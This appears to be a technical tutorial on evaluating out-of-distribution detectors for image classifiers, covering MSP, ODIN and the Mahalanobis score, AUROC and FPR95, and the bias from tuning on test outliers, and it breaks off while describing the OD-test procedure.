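# Out-of-distribution detection in deep classifiers: the cross-dataset test and its pitfalls

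## The three-dataset test and how its results are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. In image classification, where most of the research takes place, these inputs are images that show none of the classes the classifier was trained to recognise. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises certain types of skin lesion. In a clinic, it may be given an image of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, and nothing in its ordinary design stops it from returning one of the diagnoses it was trained on. An OOD detector is added to the classifier to compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score passes a threshold.

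Researchers cannot collect examples of everything a classifier might be given, so they take unfamiliar images from other datasets. They train the classifier on one dataset and test whether the detector flags images from another.

### Why a classifier always names a known class

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for an input $x$ into probabilities:

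$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp f_j(x)}$$

The softmax probabilities add up to one over the known classes, with no entry for "none of these". A classifier with ten classes of animals and vehicles therefore has to label a photograph of a house number as a bird, a truck or one of the other eight. The exponential in the softmax also makes an even spread of 10% each unlikely, because it turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, the top class gets 69%, and if the tenth is 6, it gets 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average.

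A large family of networks provably gives high-confidence predictions far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a larger and larger factor $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at its own constant rate. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others then grows without limit, so the probability of its class tends to 1. This holds for almost every $x$, as long as no two classes have the same linear part in that region.

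The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. On real pictures the effect is milder. Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence in its top class was 95% on CIFAR-10's own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers. Eighty percent is far too high for pictures that belong to none of the ten classes, but it is still lower than 95%, and a detector can use that difference.

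### From two datasets to three

Hendrycks and Gimpel did so in the simplest way. Their score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) marks an input as suspicious when the classifier's highest class probability is low. It was tested by training classifiers on one dataset and measuring how well it told that dataset's test images from those of another. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and photographs of scenes, MSP reached an AUROC of 95%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. With a digit classifier and typeface characters, it reached 85%, although the classifier's average confidence on those characters was 92%. MSP became the baseline for later work. It is a post-hoc detector, meaning it is added to a finished classifier without retraining. Because its only setting is the threshold,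 two datasets are enough to test it.

ODIN, the method that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) proposed in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, has two settings. The first is a temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax:

$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x)/T)}$$

The second is the size $\varepsilon$ of a small change to the image, which nudges every pixel in whichever direction raises the top probability:

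$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

ODIN's score is $S(\tilde{x};T)$, and again low values are suspicious.

An invented example with three classes shows what the temperature does. Suppose a picture of a dog produces the logits 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck, while an unfamiliar picture produces 2.69, 0 and 0. At $T=1$ both have a top probability of 88%, so MSP cannot separate them. At $T=1000$ the dog picture scores 0.3347 and the unfamiliar one 0.3339. This tiny difference is enough, because the threshold can be set anywhere and only the order of the scores matters. At a high temperature the score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average of the others, and Liang and colleagues found that this lead tends to be larger for familiar images. The dog picture loses its advantage at $T=1$ only because the logit for cat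 is close to the logit for dog. The pixel change adds to the separation because the top probability responds more steeply to small changes in familiar images, so the same change raises their scores more.

Someone has to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$, and that takes examples of unfamiliar images. Once those images have shaped the detector, they are no longer a fair sample of the unknown. Hence the third dataset. With CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and SVHN, the test runs like this:

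1. Train the classifier on CIFAR-10, the in-distribution (ID) dataset, whose held-out images the detector should accept.
2. Choose the detector's settings so that they best separate some held-out CIFAR-10 images from Tiny ImageNet images. Tiny ImageNet supplies the fitting outliers.
3. Freeze everything, then compute scores for the remaining CIFAR-10 test images and for SVHN, which supplies the test outliers.

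In a strict test, the detector uses nothing from SVHN before step 3. ODIN's main experiments did not meet this standard. For each outlier dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ on them, and tested on the rest. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the share of Tiny ImageNet images wrongly accepted as in-distribution fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3%. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this procedure produces a separate value of $\varepsilon$ for each outlier dataset. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) also tuned their Mahalanobis score on images from each test pair. This score measures how far an input's features (the network's internal values) lie from the nearest class mean. The OD-test study introduced the first formal three-dataset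 test.

In ODIN's appendix, Liang and colleagues tuned on one outlier dataset, tested on the others, and concluded that the choice of tuning images appeared unimportant. Their results mostly support this, but the exceptions involve images cropped from LSUN, a set of scene photographs. ODIN missed 8.1% of these crops when tuned on images from the same set and 13.8% when tuned on any other. Tuning on the crops also raised the miss rate on shrunken Tiny ImageNet images from 7.5% to 14.9%. ODIN kept most of its advantage over MSP, which missed 39.3% and 40.7% in the two tests, but its error rose by more than half in the first and doubled in the second. The agreement among the other tuning sets is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they all led to the same settings for this network.

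A small stock of image datasets recurs in these experiments, and several of them change roles from one study to the next.

| Dataset | What it contains |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Small colour photographs of objects and animals, in 10 and 100 classes |
| ImageNet-1K | Photographs in 1,000 varied classes, about 1.2 million of them for training |
| Tiny ImageNet | Reduced ImageNet photographs, in 200 classes |
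| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grayscale |
| SVHN | House numbers from street-level photographs |
| Textures | Close-ups of surface patterns |
| LSUN, iSUN, Places365 | Indoor and outdoor scenes |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K, chosen for their likeness to ImageNet-1K classes |
| NINCO | 5,879 hand-checked images meant to be hard outliers for ImageNet classifiers |
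| iNaturalist | Photographs of plants and animals |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs picked from the Open Images collection |

### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

A score is the single number a detector computes for an input. It is convenient to let high scores mean "suspicious", which for MSP and ODIN only takes a change of sign. The detector then flags every input whose score reaches a threshold and accepts the rest. Take ten invented scores, five from ID images and five from outliers:

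- ID: 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60
- OOD: 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.80, 0.90

The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input. The curve plots the share of outliers flagged against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets out how to estimate the area by counting the pairs in which the OOD input gets the more suspicious score, with ties worth a half. Here there are 25 pairs. The outlier at 0.30 scores higher than three ID inputs and ties with one, for 3.5 points. Those at 0.40 and 0.55 each score higher than four, and the last two score higher than all five. The total is 21.5 out of 25, an AUROC of 86%.

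FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs. With five ID scores, accepting four would reach only 80%, so the threshold has to be just above 0.60 to accept all five. Three of the five outliers score below that threshold, so FPR95 is 60%. Most of that is due to one ID image. If it had scored 0.35 instead of 0.60, FPR95 would have dropped to 20%, while the AUROC would have risen only from 86% to 94%.

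Papers differ in which class they call "positive", and this changes what FPR95 measures. Liang and colleagues count ID images as positive, which gives the definition above, and *In or Out?* (2023) does the same. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, count outliers as positive. A false positive is then an ID image flagged as an outlier, and the threshold is set so that the detector catches 95% of the outliers. On the ten scores, the detector has to flag everything from 0.30 upwards, including two of the five ID images, so its "FPR95" is 40%. The AUROC stays at 86% because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves the order within each pair unchanged.

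Recent papers still define FPR95 in both ways. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets its threshold by the share of anomalies caught, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) sets it by the share of ID inputs accepted. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, names outliers as the positive class but defines FPR95 at the threshold where 95% of ID data is correctly classified. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) gives the two versions separate names and notes that papers citing one another switch between them without explanation. Lee and colleagues avoid the term and report the share of outliers caught when the detector accepts 95% of ID images, which equals 100% minus FPR95 when ID data sets the threshold.

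The two versions also differ in how closely they resemble real use. A deployed detector has one threshold, which can't be reset for each kind of outlier. Accepting 95% of ID images fixes such a threshold from the ID data alone, whereas catching 95% of the outliers requires a new threshold for every outlier dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single threshold, set to flag 5% of CIFAR-10 images. It missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet, 11.4% of LSUN and 50.9% of SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Its AUROC on SVHN was still 89.9%.

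### What the numbers mean in use

Both metrics also ignore how rare outliers are. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them, 100, are OOD. The detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and catches 80% of the outliers. It therefore flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs and 80 of the 100 OOD ones. Of its 575 alarms, 80 are right, about 14%. The general formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-generated images, is

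$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\, d}{\pi\, d + (1-\pi)\, a}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of outliers among all inputs, $d$ the share of outliers caught and $a$ the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake.

Catching all 100 outliers would raise the share of correct alarms only from 14% to 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% of ID inputs, while still catching 80% of outliers, would raise it to 62%. Whether 14% is acceptable depends on how much trouble an alarm causes. If a person has to examine each one, six wasted checks for every useful one may be too many. The detector does still reduce the share of outliers, from 1% of all inputs to about 0.2% of those it accepts.

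This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because they contain many outliers. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet each have 10,000 test images, and in an even mixture of the two, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when the two classes differ greatly in frequency, and they added a second metric, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of outliers. This metric helps only if that proportion is realistic, and *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* uses one outlier for every five ID images.

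### Kinds of difference between datasets

The test's difficulty depends on how the outliers differ from the ID data. Semantic shift is a change in which classes appear, and covariate shift is a change in how images look while the classes stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. For a driving system, a bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has never learned that category, while nightfall is a covariate shift because only the light has changed. In most OOD benchmarks, the detector should flag semantic shift and tolerate covariate shift, so that a blurry dog, to use Zhang and colleagues' example, still counts as a dog.

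Swapping one dataset for another usually changes both the classes and the look of the images. SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in its classes and also in its framing, colours and backgrounds, so a detector that separates the two may be responding to either kind of difference. One way to hold the look roughly constant is to split a single dataset by class, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe as the standard procedure in the neighbouring field of open-set recognition. Liang and colleagues tried this with ODIN, training on 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and using the other 20 as outliers. ODIN's FPR95 was 81.1%, against 84.1% for MSP, so nearly all of its advantage had gone.

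Near-OOD and far-OOD are looser terms for test outliers that are similar to the ID data and those that are plainly different. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group, because they also show particular objects, and MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365 in the far group. ImageNet's thousand classes leave little that is clearly unrelated, so for that ID dataset they sorted the outlier datasets by how hard they were to detect. An earlier version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined the groups differently: near-OOD data differ from the ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD data also show an obvious covariate shift. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) adds a middle group between near and far.

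How the images are prepared can also move a dataset along this scale. Liang and colleagues made two versions of Tiny ImageNet, one by cropping small patches from the pictures and the other by shrinking whole pictures to the same size. By a statistical measure of distance between sets of images, the shrunken pictures were much closer to CIFAR-100 (0.088) than the patches were (0.41). With a CIFAR-100 classifier, ODIN's FPR95 was 44.3% on the shrunken pictures and 17.3% on the patches.

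## The 2018 Mahalanobis experiment

The Mahalanobis score is computed from the classifier's features, whereas MSP and ODIN start from its logits. Lee and colleagues tested a detector built on this score with two network designs, three ID datasets and three outlier datasets per ID dataset. It beat ODIN on all 18 combinations. With a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the detector caught 90.9% of LSUN scenes at a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-100 images, while ODIN caught 45.6%.

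Both results came after tuning on images from the same dataset as the test outliers. The new detector has more parameters to tune than ODIN, and on some pairs of datasets its performance depends heavily on those images.

### Gaussian classes and the softmax

The idea behind the detector is a link between the softmax and the Gaussian distribution. Write $z = f(x)$ for an image's penultimate features, those just before the final classification layer. Suppose that the features of class $c$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$, and that all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The mean is the centre of the class's cloud of points, and the covariance describes how far the cloud extends in each direction. With $d$ features, the density is

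$$p(z \mid c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d |\Sigma|}} \exp\Big(-\tfrac12 (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)\Big)$$

If a share $\beta_c$ of all inputs belongs to class $c$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class once the features are known:

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\beta_c\, p(z \mid c)}{\sum_j \beta_j\, p(z \mid j)}$$

Multiplying out the exponent of the Gaussian produces three terms:

$$-\tfrac12 z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \;+\; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \;-\; \tfrac12 \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

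The term $-\tfrac12 z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$ is the same for every class, and so is the square root in front of the exponential. Both cancel in the fraction, which leaves

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top z + b_c)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top z + b_j)}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \quad b_c = \log \beta_c - \tfrac12 \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

This is a softmax over logits that are linear in the features, which is what the last layer of an ordinary classifier computes. The logits are linear because the classes share a covariance. If each class had its own $\Sigma_c$, the quadratic term would differ between classes and stay in the formula.

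Lee and colleagues conclude that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" Gaussian distributions. They are right to hedge, because a softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian features. It describes only $P(c \mid z)$, the share of each class among inputs with features $z$, and doesn't constrain how common those features are.

If two equally frequent classes have a single Gaussian feature $z$ with means −1 and 1 and variance 1, the probability of the second class is $1/(1+e^{-2z})$. If $z$ is instead spread evenly between −5 and 5, and the class label at each value is drawn with that same probability, the same softmax classifier is ideal, but neither class is Gaussian. A value of 5 is then as common as a value of 2, whereas in the first case it lies four standard deviations from the nearest mean. An OOD detector needs information about how common the features are, and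 that information was lost with the cancelled term.

Lee and colleagues cite classification accuracy as evidence that the features are Gaussian. They assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean, using the distance defined below, and compared the accuracy with that of the softmax. With ResNet, the nearest-mean method classified 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the softmax 93.6%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 77.9% and 78.1%. The gap was wider with the other design, DenseNet, on CIFAR-100 (74.0% against 77.6%) and with a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet (73.5% against 75.7%).

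These results show that the class means and one covariance matrix contain most of the information the classifier uses to tell classes apart. They are weak evidence about the densities, because the same term cancels again when choosing between classes. A conference reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper objected that it neither justified using one covariance for every class nor showed that the features were Gaussian, which the reviewer thought unlikely except deep in the network. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reported that the lengths of feature vectors vary too much for the assumption of Gaussian features with a shared covariance to hold. Even if that assumption fails, the detector can still work as long as unfamiliar images tend to lie farther from the class means than familiar ones.

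### The score, with a worked example

The means and the covariance come from the $N$ training images $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$, with $N_c$ images in class $c$:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\,\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

Each image's features enter $\hat\Sigma$ only after subtraction of their own class's mean, so the matrix measures the spread within classes and ignores the gaps between them. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

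$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

As with MSP, a low $M(x)$ suggests that $x$ is out-of-distribution. Under the Gaussian assumption, $M(x)$ equals twice the log density under the nearest class, plus a constant.

Multiplying by $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ measures distance in units of the features' own spread. Take two features and two classes with means $(0,0)$ and $(10,0)$ and covariance

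$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Within a class, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5. The points $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ are both 3 units from the first mean in ordinary Euclidean distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances from it are

$$\frac{3^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{0.25} = 2.25 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{3^2}{0.25} = 36$$

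The second mean is farther away in both cases (12.25 and 61), so the scores are −2.25 and −36. About a third of the class's points lie at least as far out as $(3,0)$, but only about one in 66 million lies at least as far out as $(0,3)$.

MSP would rank these two points in the opposite order. If the two classes are equally common, the derivation's formulas give the corresponding softmax classifier weights of $(0,0)$ for the first class and $(2.5,0)$ for the second. Its output therefore doesn't depend on the second feature, which doesn't help distinguish the classes.

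| Point | Euclidean distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Top softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 99.3% |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 36 | 99.9996% |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 6.25 | 50% |

The classifier is more confident about $(0,3)$ than about $(3,0)$, and it would be just as confident about $(0,300)$ as about $(0,3)$. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) calls the shared covariance implausible and attributes the Mahalanobis score's success to information like the second coordinate, which does not help with classification. MSP is lowest at points halfway between the classes, such as $(5,0)$. The Mahalanobis distance there is moderate, since about 4% of a class's own points lie at least that far out.

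### From one score to a detector

On its own, the score reads only the penultimate features. Lee and colleagues added scores from earlier layers and a small change to the image, much like ODIN's. The complete detector processes an image as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and take the features at the end of every block of layers. At these points the network holds a stack of two-dimensional maps, one per channel. Average each map into a single number.
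2. At each layer $\ell$, find the class mean nearest to the pooled features $f_\ell(x)$. Every layer has its own class means and its own shared covariance, computed in advance from the training images.
3. Change every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction brings the features closer to that mean:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \big(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,\hat c}\big)^\top \hat\Sigma_\ell^{-1} \big(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,\hat c}\big)\Big)$$

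4. Run the changed image through the network and compute its score $M_\ell$ at the same layer.
5. Add up the scores of all layers with a weight for each, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$, and compare the sum with the threshold.

The averaging in the first step discards where in the image a pattern appeared, but the method would hardly be feasible without averaging. A layer with 64 maps of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 numbers, and their covariance matrix would have over four billion entries. Averaging each map leaves 64 numbers, whose covariance matrix has 4,096 entries.

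As in ODIN, the pixel change helps if it raises the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. Lee and colleagues found that it often separates the two better but did not explain why. Computing the change is slow, since each layer needs its own backward pass through the network. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, timed the detector at 0.67 seconds per batch of 128 images on a DenseNet, against 0.19 seconds for ODIN.

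The layer weights come from logistic regression, a standard method for telling two groups apart. It takes images with known labels, ID or OOD, and models the probability that an image is ID as

$$P(\text{ID} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(a + \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x))\big)}$$

It then picks the constant $a$ and the weights $\alpha_\ell$ that best predict the labels. A layer tends to get a large weight if outliers lie much farther from its class means than ID images do. Lee and colleagues saw this fitting step as a safeguard against uninformative layers, because it gives them weights near zero.

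### The same outlier dataset in fitting and testing

The logistic regression cannot run without examples of outliers. Lee and colleagues set aside a validation set of 1,000 images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets and fitted the detector anew for every pair. The parts of the detector therefore came from different data:

| Part of the detector | Data used to set it |
|---|---|
| Classifier | ID training images |
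| Class means and covariance at each layer | ID training images |
| Size of the pixel change, $\varepsilon$ (11 candidate values) | Validation images from the ID dataset and the test outliers' dataset |
| Layer weights, $\alpha_\ell$ | The same validation images |

Before it was tested on SVHN, the detector learned which layers best separate SVHN images from ID images. The test used different images from the same dataset, so it involved two datasets rather than three. The reviewer quoted above objected to this, writing that someone who knows what the outliers look like faces only "a typical toy problem of two class classification". The reviewer acknowledged that earlier work had done the same but said it was time to change.

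Lee and colleagues measured what each component contributed on one pair of datasets. They used a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and took the outliers from SVHN. The detection rate is 100% minus FPR95, with the threshold set on ID data.

| Detector | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate features only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
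| with the pixel change | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| with scores from all layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain Mahalanobis score caught 22 percentage points more outliers than MSP without using any SVHN images. That comparison is fair, and it supports using the network's features to detect outliers. ODIN did much better than the plain score, but it was tuned on SVHN. The remaining 42 points of the Mahalanobis detector's gain over MSP came with the two additions, both of which have settings fitted on SVHN. The table can't show how much of this gain came from the additions themselves and how much came from fitting them on the same outlier dataset used in the test.

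The paper also tests the score on detecting adversarial images and on adding new classes to a trained classifier. Adversarial images are ones an attacker has altered slightly to fool the classifier. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the score raised AUROC against one strong attack to 95.8%, from 82.2% for the best earlier detector. In the other test, half of CIFAR-100's classes served as the new ones. A combined measure of accuracy on old and new classes reached 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for a softmax classifier with an updated last layer.

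### Adversarial images as fitting outliers

Lee and colleagues recognised that images of the right outliers may be unavailable in practice, so they repeated the 18 tests without them. For fitting outliers they took ID images and altered them with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack that changes each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error:

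$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon_{\text{FGSM}}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(x, y)\big)$$

They then chose the pixel change and the layer weights to separate these altered images from ordinary ID images. The table gives the percentage detection rate for every pair, first with settings fitted on the test outliers' own dataset, then with settings fitted on FGSM images.

| Network and ID dataset | SVHN (CIFAR-10 where SVHN is the ID dataset) | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN |
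|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.8 → 89.6 | 95.0 → 94.9 | 97.2 → 97.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.5 → 62.2 | 86.6 → 87.2 | 91.4 → 91.4 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 96.8 → 97.5 | 99.9 → 99.9 | 100 → 100 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.4 → 75.8 | 97.1 → 95.5 | 98.9 → 98.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.9 → 41.9 | 90.9 → 70.3 | 90.9 → 56.6 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 98.4 → 94.1 | 99.9 → 99.2 | 99.9 → 99.9 |

The detection rate fell by at most 4.3 points on 11 of the 18 pairs and rose slightly on two. It fell by between 20 and 50 points on the other five. The largest drop was for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, where the detection rate fell from 91.9% to 41.9% and the AUROC from 98.4% to 84.4%.

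Both columns of figures use the same classifier, class means and covariances. Only the size of the pixel change and the layer weights differ, so the entire 50-point gap comes from the choice of outliers used to fit them.

Lee and colleagues wrote that their detector, when fitted on adversarial images, outperformed even ODIN tuned on the real outliers. It did so on 15 of the 18 pairs. The three exceptions all had SVHN as the outliers, and on the worst of them ODIN detected 62.7% of the outliers, compared with 41.9% for their detector. Their detector did beat MSP on every pair, as claimed, though MSP detected only 20.3% on that worst pair.

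Using adversarial images also adds a setting, the size $\varepsilon_{\text{FGSM}}$ of the attack. Techapanurak and colleagues point out that the paper does not discuss how to choose it. In their supplementary material (2020), they reran this version of the detector on more outlier datasets, using the original code and its attack settings. With a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 97.7% on shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures and 93.0% on SVHN, but 67.1% on cropped LSUN pictures.

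Techapanurak and colleagues found that every cropped image in the collection released with ODIN has a black frame two pixels wide, apparently added by mistake. As expected, the frame made the images easier for MSP to detect, by a few points. But it made them harder to detect for the Mahalanobis detector fitted on adversarial images, whose AUROC on the cropped LSUN images rose from 67.1% to 87.0% when the frame was removed. These crops also behaved unlike the other datasets in ODIN's own tuning experiment, and the frame may be part of the reason.

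### Equal weights for every layer

*Generalized ODIN* tests the Mahalanobis detector without fitting it on any outliers, giving every layer the same weight and choosing the pixel change on ID images alone. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detection rate on SVHN was 90.6%, close to the 90.8% that Lee and colleagues reached after fitting on SVHN. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the rate on SVHN was 43.3% without fitting and 82.5% with it. For shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures and the same ID dataset, the loss was small, from 86.6% to 82.0%. The networks came from separate training runs, which could explain a difference of a point or two but probably not one of 39 points.

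The additions therefore help on some dataset pairs even without outliers to fit them on. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, however, most of the benefit depended on having the outliers in advance. The ID dataset alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

*Generalized ODIN* also tested the equal-weight detector on outliers that resembled the ID data. It split a collection of ordinary photographs by class, trained on 173 classes and used the other 172 as outliers. The detector's AUROC was 53.6%, close to chance, while MSP reached 75.1%. Lee and colleagues always took their outliers from a different dataset than the ID data, so their results don't cover this harder case.

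### Fitting on one outlier dataset and testing on another

Adversarial images are an odd substitute for real outliers. A fairer test would fit the detector's weights on one dataset of real outliers, such as Tiny ImageNet, and test them on another, such as SVHN. Neither the paper by Lee and colleagues nor its appendix includes such a test. The closest are their experiments on adversarial images, where they fitted the detector on FGSM and tested it on other attacks. AUROC mostly held up, but with the ResNet trained on SVHN it dropped from 95.7% to 72.2% on the DeepFool attack.

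A made-up two-layer example shows what can go wrong between outlier datasets. Suppose ID images lie at an average squared distance of 10 from the nearest class mean at both layers.

| Images | Average distance at early layer | Average distance at late layer |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 10 | 10 |
| Outlier dataset A | 20 | 10 |
| Outlier dataset B | 8 | 20 |

Logistic regression on A puts all the weight on the early layer, because the late layer doesn't separate A from the ID images. The resulting detector works well on A but does worse than chance on B, because B's images lie closer to the class means at the early layer than the ID images do. The same detector would find B easily if it were fitted on B. A near-zero weight protects the detector from a layer that is uninformative for one kind of outlier, but it also removes information needed to detect another kind.

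Real outlier datasets seem to differ in this way. Lee and colleagues scored each layer of a CIFAR-10 DenseNet separately and found that early layers often did better than the final features. They gave Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and the DeepFool attack as examples, but not SVHN, the only other case they plotted.

Techapanurak and colleagues ran the missing test, again with the original code. They fitted the detector on each of about a dozen outlier datasets in turn, including random noise, and tested it on the others. The table gives the AUROC on SVHN from their supplementary material. For detectors fitted on other datasets, it shows the average followed by the standard deviation.

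| Network and ID dataset | Fitted on SVHN | Fitted on other outlier datasets | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 82.9% ± 27.9 | 90.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 96.5% | 68.9% ± 29.7 | 77.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 98.6% ± 0.8 | 94.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 98.0% | 86.7% ± 16.7 | 79.8% |

With DenseNet, a detector that looked nearly perfect after fitting on SVHN did worse on average than MSP, which needs no fitting. The results varied widely. An AUROC can't exceed 100%, so a standard deviation near 30 around a mean of 69% is possible only if some of the fitted detectors scored below 50%. Those detectors gave house numbers higher familiarity scores than CIFAR-100 test images, as in the invented example. But on the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the choice of fitting outliers made almost no difference.

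Choosing which outliers to fit on by eye would not be a reliable remedy. Techapanurak and colleagues suspect that fitting on adversarial images works only when they resemble the true outliers. This is plausible, but it is unclear what kind of resemblance matters. With the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, they found that the best outliers to fit on for detecting Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale clothing pictures, were MNIST and notMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces. For shrunken Tiny ImageNet photographs, the best choices included two sets of scene photographs and pure Gaussian noise, which looks nothing like a photograph.

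## Testing on a third dataset: the OD-test study

Techapanurak and colleagues fitted a single detector on one outlier dataset and tested it on others. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, had already made this kind of check into a general procedure, OD-test, and applied it to a wide range of detectors. Much like Lee and colleagues' reviewer, they worried that a detector may learn to recognise only the outliers it was fitted on.

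### The procedure

OD-test uses a source dataset (the ID dataset) and a collection of outlier datasets. It splits the source dataset into training, validation and test images.

1. Train whatever model the method needs, such as a classifier, on the source's training images. This leaves a family of possible reject rules, whose remaining settings are still open.
2. Pick one outlier dataset and choose the rule that best separates its images from the source's validation images.
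3. Freeze the rule, including its threshold. Measure its accuracy on the source's test images and an equal number of images from a different outlier dataset.
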